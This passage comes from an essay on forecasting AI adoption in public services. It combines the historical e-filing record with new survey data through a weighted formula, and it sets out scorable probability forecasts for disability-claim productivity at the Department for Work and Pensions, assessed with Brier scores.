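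HM Treasury's switching value is a good way to present a result this uncertain. With central figures for everything else, the licences stop paying for themselves when the realised share of the time saved falls below 23%. An official who cannot say whether the agency reaches that share does not know whether the purchase is worthwhile, however carefully the department has measured the savings in time. The 30% in the central case includes better service as well as cash savings, so a finance ministry that counts only cash should expect a lower share.

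### Combining the old record with new data

Neither the old record nor the new surveys should get all the weight for long. A forecaster can use a weighted average that starts close to the record and moves towards the new data as they become more reliable:

forecast = old + *w* × (new − old), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is how widely technologies differ in their speed of adoption, and *e* is the uncertainty in the new estimate. The weight *w* corresponds to ρ in Kahneman and Tversky's formula. The new data hardly change the forecast when *e* is large compared with *s*, and determine it when *e* is small.

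For staff use of AI, the old value is 0.19, the yearly rise in the log-odds of e-filing, and the new value is 0.85. This example assumes that *s* is 0.3. With only two surveys, *e* might be 0.4, which makes *w*, the weight on the new value, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16), or 36%. The combined speed is then 0.19 + 0.36 × 0.66 = 0.43 a year. At that speed, use takes 6.5 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 14 years for e-filing.

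Someone who thinks that AI has little in common with e-filing would choose a larger *s*, because the old record then says less about the new case. The table compares the two views, supposing that further surveys keep giving 0.85:

| Uncertainty in the new estimate (*e*) | AI resembles older technology (*s* = 0.3) | AI could be very different (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36% weight on new data, 6.5 years | 86%, 3.7 years |
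| 0.2 | 69%, 4.3 years | 96%, 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 90%, 3.5 years | 99%, 3.3 years |

The two forecasters' estimates differ by almost three years at first and by about three months at the end. A forecaster's view on whether AI is a "normal technology" affects the forecast a great deal when data are scarce, but much less after a few years of good counts. For rebuilt services, there is no comparable new estimate, so *w* is close to zero and the forecast still depends almost entirely on the old record.

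The uncertainty *e* has to cover bias as well as random error. Both British surveys recruited people from the same paid panel, and surveying that panel again would not reduce its bias. A count from an agency's own software logs would reduce *e* much more than another panel survey would. Forecasters are also likely to set *e* too low. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time.

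Cantarelli and colleagues describe several studies in which combining the reference class with a project's own data was more accurate than using either alone, although one of these studies used simulated decisions. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), however, a forecast based on precedent may miss an extreme result that lies outside every precedent. The formula would eventually adjust to such a result but could not predict it.

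### A forecast that someone can score

Many statements about AI in government can't be adjusted because they make no testable prediction. Esnaashari and colleagues, for example, open their paper by writing that AI "has the potential to transform how public services are delivered", a claim that no event in the next ten years could show to be false. This is an ordinary opening for a survey paper and was probably never meant as a prediction, but officials and consultants make the same claim as if it were one.

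A scorable version needs a source for the count, a condition on quality and a probability, as well as the usual quantity, population, level and date. For example:

There is a 10% probability that the Department for Work and Pensions will decide at least 50% more new disability benefit claims per full-time post in the financial year 2029–30 than in 2025–26, according to its own statistics, without claimants winning a larger share of appeals.

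The level and the probability are illustrations. The probability is low because 50% more claims is a demanding test. The Land Registry's 19% fall in unit cost, one of the better results of the e-government years, amounts to about 23% more work for the same money. A forecaster who expects AI agents to handle whole claims might say 60%.

If a forecast gives a probability, readers can later compare it with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

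| | 10% forecast | 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per post rise by 50% or more | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| They rise by less | 0.01 | 0.36 |

One result proves little, since an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens. Over 20 or 30 such forecasts, the average score would show who had judged the speed of change better. Giving probabilities for several levels, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, also helps, because a rise of 48% then doesn't count the same as no rise.

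The forecaster should set a few more conditions in advance. If the department stops publishing the figures, the forecast should be void, because otherwise whoever controls the statistics could influence how the forecast is scored. If Parliament simplifies the benefit, claims per post could rise without any help from AI, so the forecast should name the rule changes that would cancel it. The department would also have to define now what counts as deciding a claim. An AI agent that rejects incomplete forms within seconds could greatly increase the number of decisions, even if officials still did as much work as before on the people who applied again.
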